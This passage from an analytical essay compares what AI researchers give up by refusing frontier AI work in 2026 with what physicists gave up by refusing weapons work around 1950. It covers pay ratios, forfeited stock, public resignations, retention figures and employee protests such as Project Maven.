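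- **Passports.** In 1952 the State Department refused one to the chemist Linus Pauling, who opposed nuclear weapons, and he missed a London meeting about his own research on proteins. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee summoned him and asked whether communists were behind his petition against nuclear tests.

Oppenheimer, the best-known case, advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but he didn't refuse to build it and welcomed the Teller–Ulam design when it appeared. The charges that led to his 1954 hearing included discouraging others from working on the bomb. The AEC took away his clearance, officially because of his character and associations, and his career as a government adviser ended. He remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Conant had also opposed the hydrogen bomb, and in 1950 he lost an election for president of the National Academy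 of Sciences. A chemist who supported the bomb later told the FBI he had helped defeat Conant.

Among physicists, Teller probably faced the harshest social penalty. Many shunned him for testifying against his colleague Oppenheimer, and some refused to shake his hand, though they had mostly tolerated his work on the bomb.

In Britain, Rotblat found that senior members of the Atomic Scientists' Association, which he had helped set up, blocked statements against nuclear weapons once the government decided to build its own bomb. His *The Early Days of Pugwash*, in Physics Today, also describes how people in the West branded scientists who met Soviet colleagues as communists or dupes, though he kept his own professorship throughout.

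The Soviet Union punished Pyotr Kapitsa far more severely. In 1945 Stalin put him on the committee in charge of the bomb, under Lavrenty Beria, who had run the secret police. Kapitsa wrote to Stalin and asked to leave the committee. In his letters he objected mainly to Beria's management and to copying the American design, though admirers have called him a conscientious refuser. In 1946 the government took away his institute. He spent the next several years at his country house, doing experiments in an outbuilding, and got the institute back only in 1955, after Stalin had died and Beria had been shot. He won a Nobel Prize in 1978.

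### Who is missing from the record

Almost everyone in these accounts was famous or became so. Fame made refusing easier, because a physicist of Bethe's or Feynman's standing could count on other offers. It is also why people recorded their refusals. A young physicist who turned down Los Alamos in 1950 and then failed to get a university post would have left little trace. The physicists Rotblat knew to be worried about their careers stayed on, so nobody can tell whether their fears were justified.

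Watkins describes one case from Born's memoirs. Helen Smith was studying physics under Born in Edinburgh when she heard about Hiroshima. She gave up the subject, trained in law and became a successful lawyer in Aberdeen. Born wished more scientists would follow her example. The only other Scottish student who worked with him during his time there, whom he doesn't name, also left physics.

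## Does refusal cost an AI researcher more than it cost a physicist?

Refusal costs most people with an offer from a frontier AI company more than it cost a physicist. An American physicist with a doctorate who left government for a university in 1951 typically gave up a fifth of his income. A mid-career AI researcher who leaves a frontier company for a university in 2026 gives up 85% to 94%, counting stock. But physicists ran a bigger risk of trouble with the government, and some early employees of AI companies are now so rich that refusing is a smaller sacrifice for them than it was for the physicist.

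| | Physicist declining weapons work, about 1950 | AI researcher declining frontier work, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, as a multiple of university pay | 1.25 | 2 to 8 for a new PhD, 6.5 to 16 in mid-career, 27 or more for a star |
| Equity forfeited | None | None before joining; $500,000 or $31.4 million in two worked examples of leaving halfway through vesting |
| Continuing one's research | Usually yes, often on the same accelerators | Yes with about four GPUs, but no training of frontier models |
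| Other employers | More vacancies than applicants; industry paid as well as government | Many, but only rival frontier AI companies pay as much |
| Legal and political penalties | Loss of a clearance, passport or job, mostly for politics or public statements | No comparable government campaign; visa holders may have 60 days to find a new sponsor |
| Visibility | Mostly private letters and conversations | Often private too, but one post can reach millions |

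The pay at other employers matters more than the number of them. In 1951 a physicist with a doctorate who objected to weapons could often move to private industry without a pay cut. Of the physicists whose incomes Sharp and Wood analysed, 15% worked for government, 47% for colleges and universities, and 31% for manufacturers. An AI researcher can match her pay only at another frontier AI company, which doesn't help if she thinks nobody should build superintelligence.

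Refusals are also more public now. Historians had to reconstruct many of the refusals of 1950 from letters, and Rotblat had to hide his reason for leaving. Jacob Coxon's resignation post has had more than 115 million views, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Publicity probably makes it harder for a researcher to return to the industry, but it also makes the refusal more likely to influence others.

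### The pay gap, in dollars and in logarithms

In today's money, the physicist lost roughly $20,000 a year. The mid-career AI researcher loses $1.1 million to $2.9 million, or 55 to 145 times as much.

This exaggerates the difference in hardship, because a person with $3 million a year hardly notices the last $20,000. Economists often deal with this by assuming that satisfaction rises with the natural logarithm of pay, so that each doubling of pay is worth the same amount. The loss from refusing then depends only on the ratio between the two salaries:

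```
loss = ln(pay before) - ln(pay after) = ln(pay before / pay after)
```

Each row below is for someone who takes a university post instead. Company pay includes stock except where the row says otherwise.

| Who refuses | Pay ratio | Loss per year, today's money | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicist with a doctorate, leaving government in 1951 | 1.25 | $20,000 | 0.22 |
| New AI PhD, for an assistant professorship | 2.3 to 7.6 | $230,000 to $1.1 million | 0.85 to 2.0 |
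| Mid-career AI researcher | 6.5 to 15.6 | $1.1 million to $2.9 million | 1.9 to 2.7 |
| The same researcher, salary and cash only | 2.3 to 5.3 | $260,000 to $860,000 | 0.84 to 1.7 |
| Star AI researcher | 27 to 206 | $9.6 million to $75 million | 3.3 to 5.3 |

On the logarithmic scale, the mid-career researcher loses eight to twelve times as much as the physicist. The difference remains large if we choose other figures for physicists. The widest pay gap between government and universities seems to have been among those with only a bachelor's degree. Preliminary figures in Physics Today give their median salaries in 1962 as $9,000 in government and $6,000 in academic jobs. That ratio of 1.5 is a loss of 0.41, less than half of what the AI researcher loses in salary and cash alone.

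The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The gap lasts for the rest of the person's career.
- Stock is worth what the company's accounts say it is worth, and the researcher treats it as certain.
- People spend the money on themselves and don't mind how much their neighbours earn.
- The logarithm is the right curve.

The pay gap may well not last. Suppose a researcher has twenty working years left, and that company pay stays high for only four of them, after which she would go to a university anyway. On Anthropic's average pay, she would earn $8.4 million over the twenty years by staying and $4 million by leaving now, a loss of 0.75. On the average pay at OpenAI's London office, she would earn $15.6 million by staying, and the loss from leaving would be 1.4. In these two cases she would lose three to six times as much as a physicist whose pay gap lasted all twenty years.

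The choice of curve matters even more. Suppose satisfaction flattens out faster, so that each doubling of pay adds only half as much satisfaction as the doubling before it (satisfaction is minus one divided by pay). The loss then also depends on how much people earn after they refuse. The physicist fell from about $100,000 to $80,000 in today's money, while the AI researcher falls from millions to $199,000, about two and a half times what he ended up with. On this curve she loses less than twice as much satisfaction as he did.

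Refusing costs a mid-career AI researcher more pay than it cost a physicist on every version of the calculation, but the multiple ranges from under 2 to 145. Some people think AI researchers face an extraordinary financial temptation, and others think they could easily afford to quit. The two groups may agree about all the salaries and disagree only about how much a second or third million is worth.

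### Were the penalties for physicists worse?

Some physicists faced worse penalties, which the pay comparison leaves out. In the 1950s, some Americans lost clearances, passports or jobs, and physicists in other countries were punished too. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who ran France's atomic energy commission, launched the Stockholm Appeal for a ban on nuclear weapons in 1950. The government then dismissed him, and France later started making a bomb, according to *Neutrino Physics in Historical Context* (2019). He was also a prominent communist, so it's hard to say how much the appeal contributed to his dismissal.

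A physicist who had to spend the rest of his career on a tenth of a professor's pay would suffer a further logarithmic loss of 2.3. If refusing carried the risk of such a penalty, its probability would have to be about 72% for his expected loss to match the mid-career AI researcher's 1.9, or about 23% if her high pay lasts only four years.

Nothing in the record suggests that Americans who quietly declined weapons work ran a risk of that size, though the risk was presumably much higher for those who also campaigned. But losing a passport, or knowing that agents are following you, is bad in ways that a pay cut isn't, and some people would rather lose a million dollars than go through either.

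AI researchers have so far had more to fear from employers than from governments. Under OpenAI's old exit papers, departing staff risked a severe penalty, but from the company rather than the state. This could change if governments come to treat frontier models as they treated the atomic bomb.

### Can a researcher refuse only the dangerous part?

A physicist could often refuse weapons work and stay in physics, because most of the science was separable from the weapon. The historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina explain why in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. By 1942 physicists had spent about half a century working out how atoms and nuclei behave. The remaining problems were in engineering, such as how to separate enough uranium-235 and how to detonate plutonium. The government classified the answers to those problems, but physicists published basic research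 both before and after the war. Someone who wanted to avoid weapons work could usually tell whether a project involved it.

Most physicists also worked in fields some distance from weapons research. In a 1951 survey that Seltzer and Cain cite, only 15% named nuclear physics as their strongest field. But Seltzer and Cain also report that much nuclear research had military and industrial aims, and the 18% who specialised in electronics had many skills the armed forces could use.

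An AI researcher can't draw such a line, because the same model answers customers' questions, writes software and, in the "virtuous cycle" that Anthropic describes to investors, helps to build the next model. A better method of pre-training improves the model at all of these tasks at once.

Jacob Coxon spent three years on pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic, then moved to safety research a week before he resigned. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, the new role didn't relieve his "feeling of impending doom". Safety research may not be separate from commercial work either. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as safety research, and it became one of the methods that made ChatGPT useful enough to sell.

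Plenty of AI work, including weather forecasting and reading medical scans, has little to do with frontier models, which weakens the argument. Someone who gives up work on superintelligence can still be an AI researcher, much as someone who gave up work on bombs could still be a physicist.

How much a researcher gives up by refusing also depends on the objection. A physicist who objected only to weapons could easily separate them from the rest of physics, but one who objected to all military money was about as badly placed as an AI researcher who won't touch a frontier model. An AI researcher who objects only to military uses can ask for a different project. The argument that AI researchers give up more is strongest for the people this disapproval is aimed at, those who think the general-purpose model is itself the danger.

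### What has been written about the parallel

Published comparisons of AI researchers with the atomic scientists are mostly about duty and control. They seldom cover what a researcher would lose by refusing, but some of the disagreements among them are relevant to that question.

Commentators disagree about whether private profit sets AI development apart from the atomic bomb project. Mint's opinion column *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the two projects "polar opposites" because a government started and ran the bomb project, while private companies started and run AI development. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* argues that many of the supposed differences, including the profit motive, are overstated, though it also reports that Anthropic's founders and staff held $433 billion of shares after the first day of trading. Common Dreams may be right about the moral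 responsibility of the people involved, but the column is much closer to the truth about what they would give up, since the physicists had no equity to lose.

Martin and Halina agree with the column on this, though two of the five differences they listed in 2019 are now harder to defend. They thought no AI programme came near the scale of the Manhattan Project, which they estimated cost about $30 billion in today's money. Anthropic now spends that much on computing and infrastructure in about nine months. They also thought worries about AI didn't approach the fear of a Nazi bomb, which would be hard to say now of the people who work on AI. Their point about incentives has held up better. The war gathered most of the relevant experts into a single project, while competition for profit spreads them across companies.

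People also disagree about whether the atomic scientists achieved anything. In The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, the political scientist John Mark Hansen presents the Chicago group around Leo Szilard as a model for AI developers, crediting it with helping to win civilian control of atomic energy and, later, arms control agreements. Martin and Halina point to the Franck Report, in which members of the same group urged the government not to use the bomb against Japan, and conclude that the scientists failed to control the bomb. Both can be right, because the scientists lost the argument over using it in 1945 but had more success with the laws that followed. These physicists were lobbying, though, and few of them had refused to do the work, so Rotblat is a better precedent for an AI researcher who is considering resigning.

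A third line of criticism is that the famous dissenters gave up less than people think. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, reviews a book by the historian Benjamin Wilson about scientists who advised governments, campaigned for arms control and worked for weapons makers, all at the same time. Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin became known in 1968 for an article against a weapon meant to protect cities from missiles. By Wilson's account, their first draft had supported the weapon, and both held contracts with weapons makers at the time. Matias, who says he isn't a historian, sees the same pattern in AI insiders who criticise the industry mildly and go on profiting from it. If Wilson is right, a physicist in the 1960s could criticise a weapon publicly and keep his consulting fees, giving up about as little as an AI researcher who signs an open letter today.

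AI researchers disagree about the parallel too. An AI scientist writing in Scientific American fears that a future Peace Prize will go to the people who clean up after the field, and doesn't want colleagues to "repeat the nuclear weapons story". *AI researchers' challenges*, published in Interconnects, a newsletter for people in the field, argues that some of the atomic analogies fail for technical reasons, but that the way the bomb changed scientific society is still worth understanding.

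Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, compares AI workers with people on the Manhattan Project. He describes an AI worker who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50%. Asked why they worked at an AI start-up, the worker said that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car" (*Michael Nielsen remarks on Oppenheimer*). A professor's salary would buy both in most of the United States, so the answer suggests that habit and comfort keep some people in their jobs more than the size of the offer does, although it is only one person's remark.

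Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, stresses the power that scarcity gives AI researchers. He compares them with the nuclear scientists and strategists who helped to bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, but notes doubts that AI researchers are as united. He quotes Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who advised researchers to "vote with their feet" because there weren't enough of them to go around. At the time, people with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Scarcity has since made researchers more valuable to employers, so they have more to lose by using that power.

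### Who pays more than the physicists did?

Most new graduates give up nothing by refusing frontier work, because no frontier AI company has offered them a job. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, while about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. The 5,000 is probably out of date, since Anthropic alone now has 5,300 staff of all kinds, but the companies still employ a small part of the field.

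If she turns down such an offer to become an assistant professor, her logarithmic loss is 0.85 to 2.0. If the best she can get is a postdoctoral post, it is 1.6 to 2.7. A physicist in his early thirties who left government for a university lost about 0.14. But unlike people already inside, she has no unvested stock or computing power to lose.

The claim that refusal costs more now best fits mid-career employees who joined in the last year or two. They lose most of their pay and any unvested stock, and they can't take their research with them. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*, Hill's Andrew Benson says that very few people have left and that they understood what leaving could cost them. Employees who see so many colleagues stay have little reason to think that leaving is normal.

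A wealthy early employee's loss from refusing depends on how much of her fortune has vested. If her award is worth $62.8 million and half of it has vested, resigning halves her wealth, a loss of 0.69, which is still three times the physicist's. Once four fifths have vested, she would forfeit only a fifth, the same share the physicist gave up. An award that vests evenly over four years reaches that point after about three years and two months, and after that she would lose less than he did. Someone with $82 million fully vested who leaves for a professorship, giving up four more years at Anthropic's average pay, loses about 0.05.

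Vested stock now gives AI researchers some of the security that fame gave Feynman and Wiener, who could refuse because they were bound to be all right. But it protects different people, because physicists earned their fame largely through their work, and an employee's vested stock depends mostly on when she joined.

The logarithm doesn't apply to a wealthy employee who means to give the money away. Her tenth million does as much good as her first, so the dollar comparison is right for her. Anthropic increases the amount at stake by matching donations. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, staff who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three for every one. If the match also covers shares that vest later, and an early employee forfeits $10 million of stock, half of it meant for charity, the causes she supports lose $20 million.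 She may believe that the money would do more good than her resignation. A critic would answer that she can only give it away by doing work she thinks is dangerous.

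## Does money decide whether individual researchers stay or leave?

Money alone doesn't decide whether researchers stay or leave, judging by the few whose reasons are public. Researchers have resigned over safety both before and after their stock vested, and one of them expected to lose most of his family's wealth. For the thousands who stay, money is one explanation among several, and nobody has published a study that separates these explanations. The evidence is thin, but money probably affects when people leave and where they go more than whether they come to object.

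### Jacob Coxon's shares

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for caution, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. He concluded that Anthropic was in the same race. On 8 September, after four months at the company, he announced his resignation on X. Had he stayed two more months, he would have received his first Anthropic stock, shortly before the company's listing. Nobody has published the size of his grant.

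He told Mills the next day that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He gave up the stock because he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners.

Several people with more to lose backed Coxon. Besides Hubinger, Nolan quotes Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic and wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) notes that colleagues called Coxon's posts "broadly accurate" and that Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Amodei then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. Outside the industry, the investor Bill Ackman called the posts worrying, and the writer Alex Berenson said that no economic gain justified such a gamble, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic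 araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* (2026).

The criticism came mostly in November and was about the stock he still had. On 9 November Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, publicly asked Coxon why he hadn't given up his OpenAI shares. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* quotes the reply. "I like money, bro," Coxon wrote. "I agree, it's blood money." Reich suggested that giving it away would make him more credible. Coxon agreed, but said he would do it only if he thought it would change anything. When Reich pressed him, he conceded that he was dodging the question. He has not disclosed how many shares he holds.

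People on social media ridiculed him, and a few days later he promised to donate all proceeds from the shares to AI safety organisations, without naming any (AFP, in The Standard, 2026). OpenAI was valued at $1.25 trillion in a private funding round that month and may list in 2027, so the sum could be large.

Coxon doubts that a donation would change anything, which is a version of the argument that one person's sacrifice makes no difference. That argument applies better to refusing a job, which someone else can do, than to funding a safety group that may have no other donor.

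He also told Reich that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more effect by staying to do safety research. He didn't rule out going back. By the day of the listing, he was telling AFP that only political action would slow the companies down. Boursorama's *“Dingue” de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), the French version of the interview, adds that most of his former colleagues had just become multimillionaires.

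### Three others who left

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on governance. He left in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He wouldn't sign the exit agreement because he wanted to stay free to criticise the company. He expected this to cost him vested equity that the New York Times put at about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. OpenAI later let him keep it.

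Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril" and said that he might study poetry. In the letter, he wrote about several crises besides AI and didn't accuse Anthropic of any particular wrong, so his resignation is the weakest of the four examples of refusal.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, left the company in late September 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic in October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems improve. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

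| | Time at the company | Had stock vested? | What leaving put at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | About two years at OpenAI | Yes | About $1.7 million of vested equity, which he kept in the end |
| Sharma | About two years at Anthropic | Presumably some | Unvested stock of unknown value |
| Coxon | Four months at Anthropic | None there, but he holds OpenAI stock | His whole Anthropic grant, of unknown value |
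| Robinson | Three and a half years at OpenAI | Presumably most of his first grant | Unvested stock of unknown value |

Neither Sharma nor Robinson seems to have discussed his stock in public, so "presumably" marks an inference from the usual vesting schedules. On an even four-year schedule, Robinson would have owned seven eighths of his first grant.

The prospect of losing unvested stock evidently wasn't enough to keep Coxon from leaving, even two months before it vested. But his OpenAI shares must have made it easier to leave, and he might have decided differently if Anthropic had been his first employer. Kokotajlo is the clearest case of someone who didn't let money decide. He could have left quietly and kept everything, but he risked his vested wealth for the right to speak.

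### Why a sacrifice makes a warning easier to believe

Economists call an act like Coxon's a costly signal. In Michael Spence's 1973 model, education can show that a worker is able even if it teaches nothing, as long as less able people find it harder to get. Similarly, quitting before any stock vests is a bigger sacrifice for someone who doesn't believe the warning, because that person expects to live to enjoy the money.

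A listener can put rough numbers on this:

```
odds that he means it, afterwards =
    odds beforehand  x  chance a sincere person would do this
                        --------------------------------------
                        chance an insincere person would do this
```

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer starts with even odds that a researcher is sincere. If one sincere researcher in 50 would quit before their stock vested, but only one insincere researcher in 1,000 would, then seeing the researcher quit before vesting raises the odds to 20 to 1, or about 95%. More researchers of both kinds would quit after vesting. If one in 20 sincere researchers and one in 50 insincere ones would do so, seeing the researcher quit then raises the odds only to 2.5 to 1, or about 71%.

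NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* also concludes that giving up real money makes a warning harder to brush off. But the forfeited stock isn't what made Coxon famous. Most people couldn't have known about it before Mills reported it, and by then Coxon's announcement already had more than 115 million views, at least two thirds of the 169 million that paddo counted four days later.

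Coxon's sacrifice shows that he believes his warning, but it doesn't improve his judgement or make him more likely to be right. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements announcing that the world would end on 21 May. He was clearly sincere, and he was wrong. Judging Coxon's forecast requires looking at the evidence about AI systems and at how accurate earlier predictions about AI by people in his position have been.

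Insiders did not dispute Coxon's sincerity. Hubinger and Marks, who still work at Anthropic, hold much the same view of the danger as he does, but they disagree with him about whether a careful company should stay in the race. The stock he lost is not evidence on that question.

A signal is also only as strong as its net cost, which outsiders often can't see:

- Coxon lost a grant of unknown size and kept a stake of unknown size, so nobody can say what share of his wealth he gave up.
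- A resignation can bring attention, speaking invitations and a new career. Some people have claimed that the public resignations are a coordinated effort to win government intervention, which those accused deny, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*. Robinson hired a public relations firm to handle the attention but said that the decision to speak was entirely his own.
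- A promise to give is weaker than a gift. Coxon made his after a few days of mockery, and he may not be able to sell for some time. Lake (2026), in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*, makes a similar point about Clark, whose pledge to give away 80% of his equity is revocable.

Giving up money can make people more suspicious. Sam Altman could have taken equity in OpenAI but didn't, and he later called that decision a "big trust-destroying thing", according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*. He has large investments elsewhere, and people who can't see why someone would refuse billions tend to look for a hidden reason.

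Reich thought Coxon's OpenAI shares undermined him, but Coxon would lose money on those shares if his warnings led to strict regulation. In that respect, criticizing OpenAI cost him more than criticizing Anthropic did. A cynic would answer that frightening claims about a technology's power can also attract investors.

### How many stay?

The best-known comparison is by SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles. In 2025 it put two-year retention at 80% for Anthropic, 78% for Google DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta. It also found that engineers were about eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as from Anthropic to OpenAI.

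Pay doesn't explain that order very well, because OpenAI gave its staff more stock than almost any start-up before it and still lost a third of them within two years. But people who expected Anthropic's shares to rise faster also had a financial reason to prefer it. The figures predate Meta's summer 2025 recruiting drive. They also count everyone who leaves, including people who were fired or joined a competitor, and very few of these departures are refusals.

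Lists of senior departures have the same weakness. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* names ten other prominent people who left OpenAI in 2026. They include the chief marketing officer and chief revenue officer as well as the heads of ethics and safety systems, and the article doesn't give their reasons for leaving.

Nobody has yet published attrition figures for Anthropic since the listing. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the question on the first day of trading. Most staff can't sell much stock until early 2027, so departures in November 2026 would be weak evidence of the listing's effect.

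Two older studies suggest what to expect. Serdar Aldatmaz, Paige Ouimet and Edward Van Wesep (2018) found that large grants of stock options to staff at every level delayed departures without preventing them. Fewer people left in the first years after a grant, but enough extra people left in the third year to cancel out the earlier fall. Shai Bernstein (2015) compared companies that went public with companies that filed to do so and then withdrew. Inventors were more likely to leave the companies that went public, and those who stayed produced less influential patents. Neither study was about conscience, and many of the people who left probably went to another company in the same business.

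### What people say they want

No published survey seems to have asked the staff of frontier AI companies what would make them leave. The closest is a survey by Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues (2021), which asked 524 researchers with papers at two leading AI conferences what affected their choice of country. Professional opportunities came first, ahead of lifestyle and culture, politics, and personal relationships. This is weak evidence about the role of money, because "professional opportunities" could mean salary, colleagues, or computing power.

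Answers about pay are also unreliable. Sara Rynes, Barry Gerhart and Kathleen Minette reviewed the evidence in 2004 and concluded that people's behaviour suggests pay matters more to them than they say. AI researchers have even more reason to play it down, because staying for the mission sounds much better than staying for the stock.

Refusing a larger offer is better evidence, because the researcher gives up money. In 2025, when Meta was offering very large pay packages, Ben Mann said that his Anthropic colleagues could at best make money at Meta, while at Anthropic they could affect the future of humanity. Amodei said that many had turned Meta down, and that he wouldn't match its offers because it would be unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally good colleague.

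Both men had an interest in saying so, and the refusals proved profitable. An Anthropic employee whose stock was worth $20 million at the end of 2025, at the price in the prospectus, had about $94 million at the listing price eleven months later. Nobody could have been sure of that gain when the offers came, but employees who were optimistic about the company would have stayed for the money too.

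### Explanations that compete with money

Anthropic prefers to explain researchers' choices by its mission. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most early employees came from the AI safety community, many of them through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. At least 50 current and former staff have signed a pledge to give away a tenth of their income, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026), and about half the workforce uses the company's donation-matching scheme. Fifty people would be less than 1% of the current headcount. Three former employees and two other people told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

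Mission can also be a reason to leave. Steven Adler, formerly a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Coxon told Reich that the companies claim to support slowing down only to prevent a mass exodus of staff. He offered no proof, but if he is right, their executives think money alone won't keep people.

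Some stay because they think leaving would change nothing, or would make things worse. In his resignation thread, translated in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon described colleagues at Anthropic who understand the risks but believe that nobody else will act responsibly. He asked researchers not to put their heads down and tell themselves that it is happening anyway. According to Playtech, Robinson decided instead that the pressure had to come from outside. He said he could have stayed and fought for changes in staffing and culture, but his team was always too busy with the next launch.

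Colleagues and access to the best models are probably strong reasons too, though harder to document. Each explanation predicts something different about departures:

| If people stay mainly for | Those who leave would be | They would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Money | People with little unvested stock | Just after a vesting date or a chance to sell |
| Mission | People who joined because of safety | After the company breaks a promise, whatever it costs them |
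| Colleagues | Team-mates of someone who has left | Soon after that person |
| The best models | Mostly people joining a rival | When another company takes the lead |
| The belief that leaving is useless | People who see a role for themselves outside | When outsiders start to win political fights |

### How to tell them apart

Simply comparing Anthropic's early staff with its recent hires wouldn't show whether money decides who stays. The earliest employees are both the most committed to the mission and the richest, so if they stayed, either could be the reason, and if they left, it could be because they felt betrayed or because they could afford to.

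A better study would compare people who differ only in their financial incentives. OpenAI made such a study possible in 2025, when it shortened its vesting cliff and later removed it. People hired shortly before and shortly after each change had the same employer, models and colleagues. If the earlier hires tended to wait for the cliff before leaving and the later hires left whenever they liked, the difference would be the effect of money. The changes may also have applied to some existing staff, which would make the comparison less clear.

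Another study could compare engineers hired just before a new valuation raised the share price with those hired a month later, just after it. Both groups would get grants of similar dollar value, but at very different share prices, so a year later the earlier hires may have unvested stock worth several times as much. If the two groups are equally likely to leave, unvested stock matters less than most people assume.

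Researchers could also offer people hypothetical jobs and vary the pay, the employer's safety record and the available compute at random. Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais (2017) did something similar with real applicants for call-centre jobs, and found that the average applicant would take about 8% less pay to work from home. Such a study could include the last explanation by making the harm certain to happen whether or not a participant takes the job, as the experiments by Schneider and colleagues did.

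Nobody seems to have published any of these studies on AI researchers. The companies have records of stock grants and resignations but little reason to share them. An outsider could get departure dates from public profiles, as SignalFire did, but would have to guess how much stock each person left behind.

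## What has employee refusal achieved since Project Maven?

Staff who refuse together have occasionally stopped an AI project, and once they overturned a company's board, but most of their campaigns have failed. A large company hardly notices one resignation, but if several hundred people threaten to leave at once, it has to weigh losing them against giving in.

### When does an employer give way?

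Roughly, an employer gives way when:

```
people who would leave  x  cost of losing each one
    >  value of the disputed work  +  cost of encouraging the next protest
```

Staff therefore have most leverage when they are hard to replace, when many would leave together, and when the work they object to is worth little to the employer. The employer has to guess how many would leave. Signing a petition requires little sacrifice, so a manager probably learns more from a few resignations than from another thousand signatures.

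Suppose 4,000 employees sign a petition against a $15 million contract, and each departure would cost the company $500,000 in recruiting and lost work. (The last figure is invented, but the others are close to those of Project Maven.) If one signatory in a hundred leaves, the 40 departures cost $20 million, so the company should drop the contract. If the contract is worth $250 million, the company should keep it unless 500 signatories leave, or one in eight. If the signatories are specialists who would cost $2 million each to lose, 125 departures are enough.

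The formula leaves out bad publicity, which can drive away customers and recruits even when nobody resigns. It also omits the employer's other option of dismissing the organisers and hoping everyone else keeps quiet.

### Project Maven, 2018

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its analysts could not keep up with the video from its drones. It wanted image-recognition software to pick out people, vehicles and other objects. Google joined that September as a subcontractor, and few of its staff knew until Gizmodo reported it in March 2018. Google said the software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses.

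Managers had worried about publicity from the start. In emails obtained by the New York Times, Fei-Fei Li, then leading AI at Google Cloud, urged colleagues to avoid any mention of AI when they announced the deal. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told staff the deal was worth $9 million. In other internal emails, managers put it at $15 million over 18 months and expected the work to grow to as much as $250 million a year.

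Employees told Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, in a letter that Google "should not be in the business of war". They wanted him to cancel the contract and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 3,100 people had signed the letter by early April, and about 4,000, a little under 5% of the workforce, had signed by mid-May. About a dozen resigned.

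Bloomberg later reported that nine engineers had also refused to build an "air gap", a feature that keeps one customer's systems physically separate from everyone else's. Managers postponed it. Those nine may have had more leverage than hundreds of signatories, because Google needed the feature to compete for secret government work.

On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles under which Google would not build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, but would keep working with the armed forces on things like cybersecurity and recruitment. The employees had stopped the contract's renewal and won about half of the policy they wanted.

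The principles had some effect at first. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the necessary certifications, so it might have lost anyway.

The Pentagon continued Project Maven without Google. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of the work, and the ceiling on its contract for the resulting Maven Smart System has since risen to about $1.3 billion. In 2024 a US military official told Bloomberg that Maven's software had helped to find targets for air strikes in the Middle East. The protest achieved the aim of Google employees who did not want to do such work themselves, but it did not prevent the work.

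Google's promise about weapons lasted six years and eight months. The company removed it in February 2025, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind defended the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI, according to News Ghana's *Hundreds of Google Staff Demand CEO Block Pentagon's Classified AI Access*. No court or regulator could enforce the promise, so it depended on Google continuing to fear its staff's reaction.

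Google had good reasons to fear its employees' reaction to Project Maven in 2018. The contract brought in about 0.01% of Google's revenue, while machine-learning engineers were scarce and could easily find other jobs.

### Dragonfly, and the campaigns that followed

Google was also developing Dragonfly, a search engine for China that would have left out whatever the Chinese government censors. After The Intercept revealed it in August 2018, about 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding more openness about the ethics of their work. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, and a few others resigned. Google's privacy reviewers complained that the developers had bypassed them, and the developers lost access to data they relied on. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended the project.

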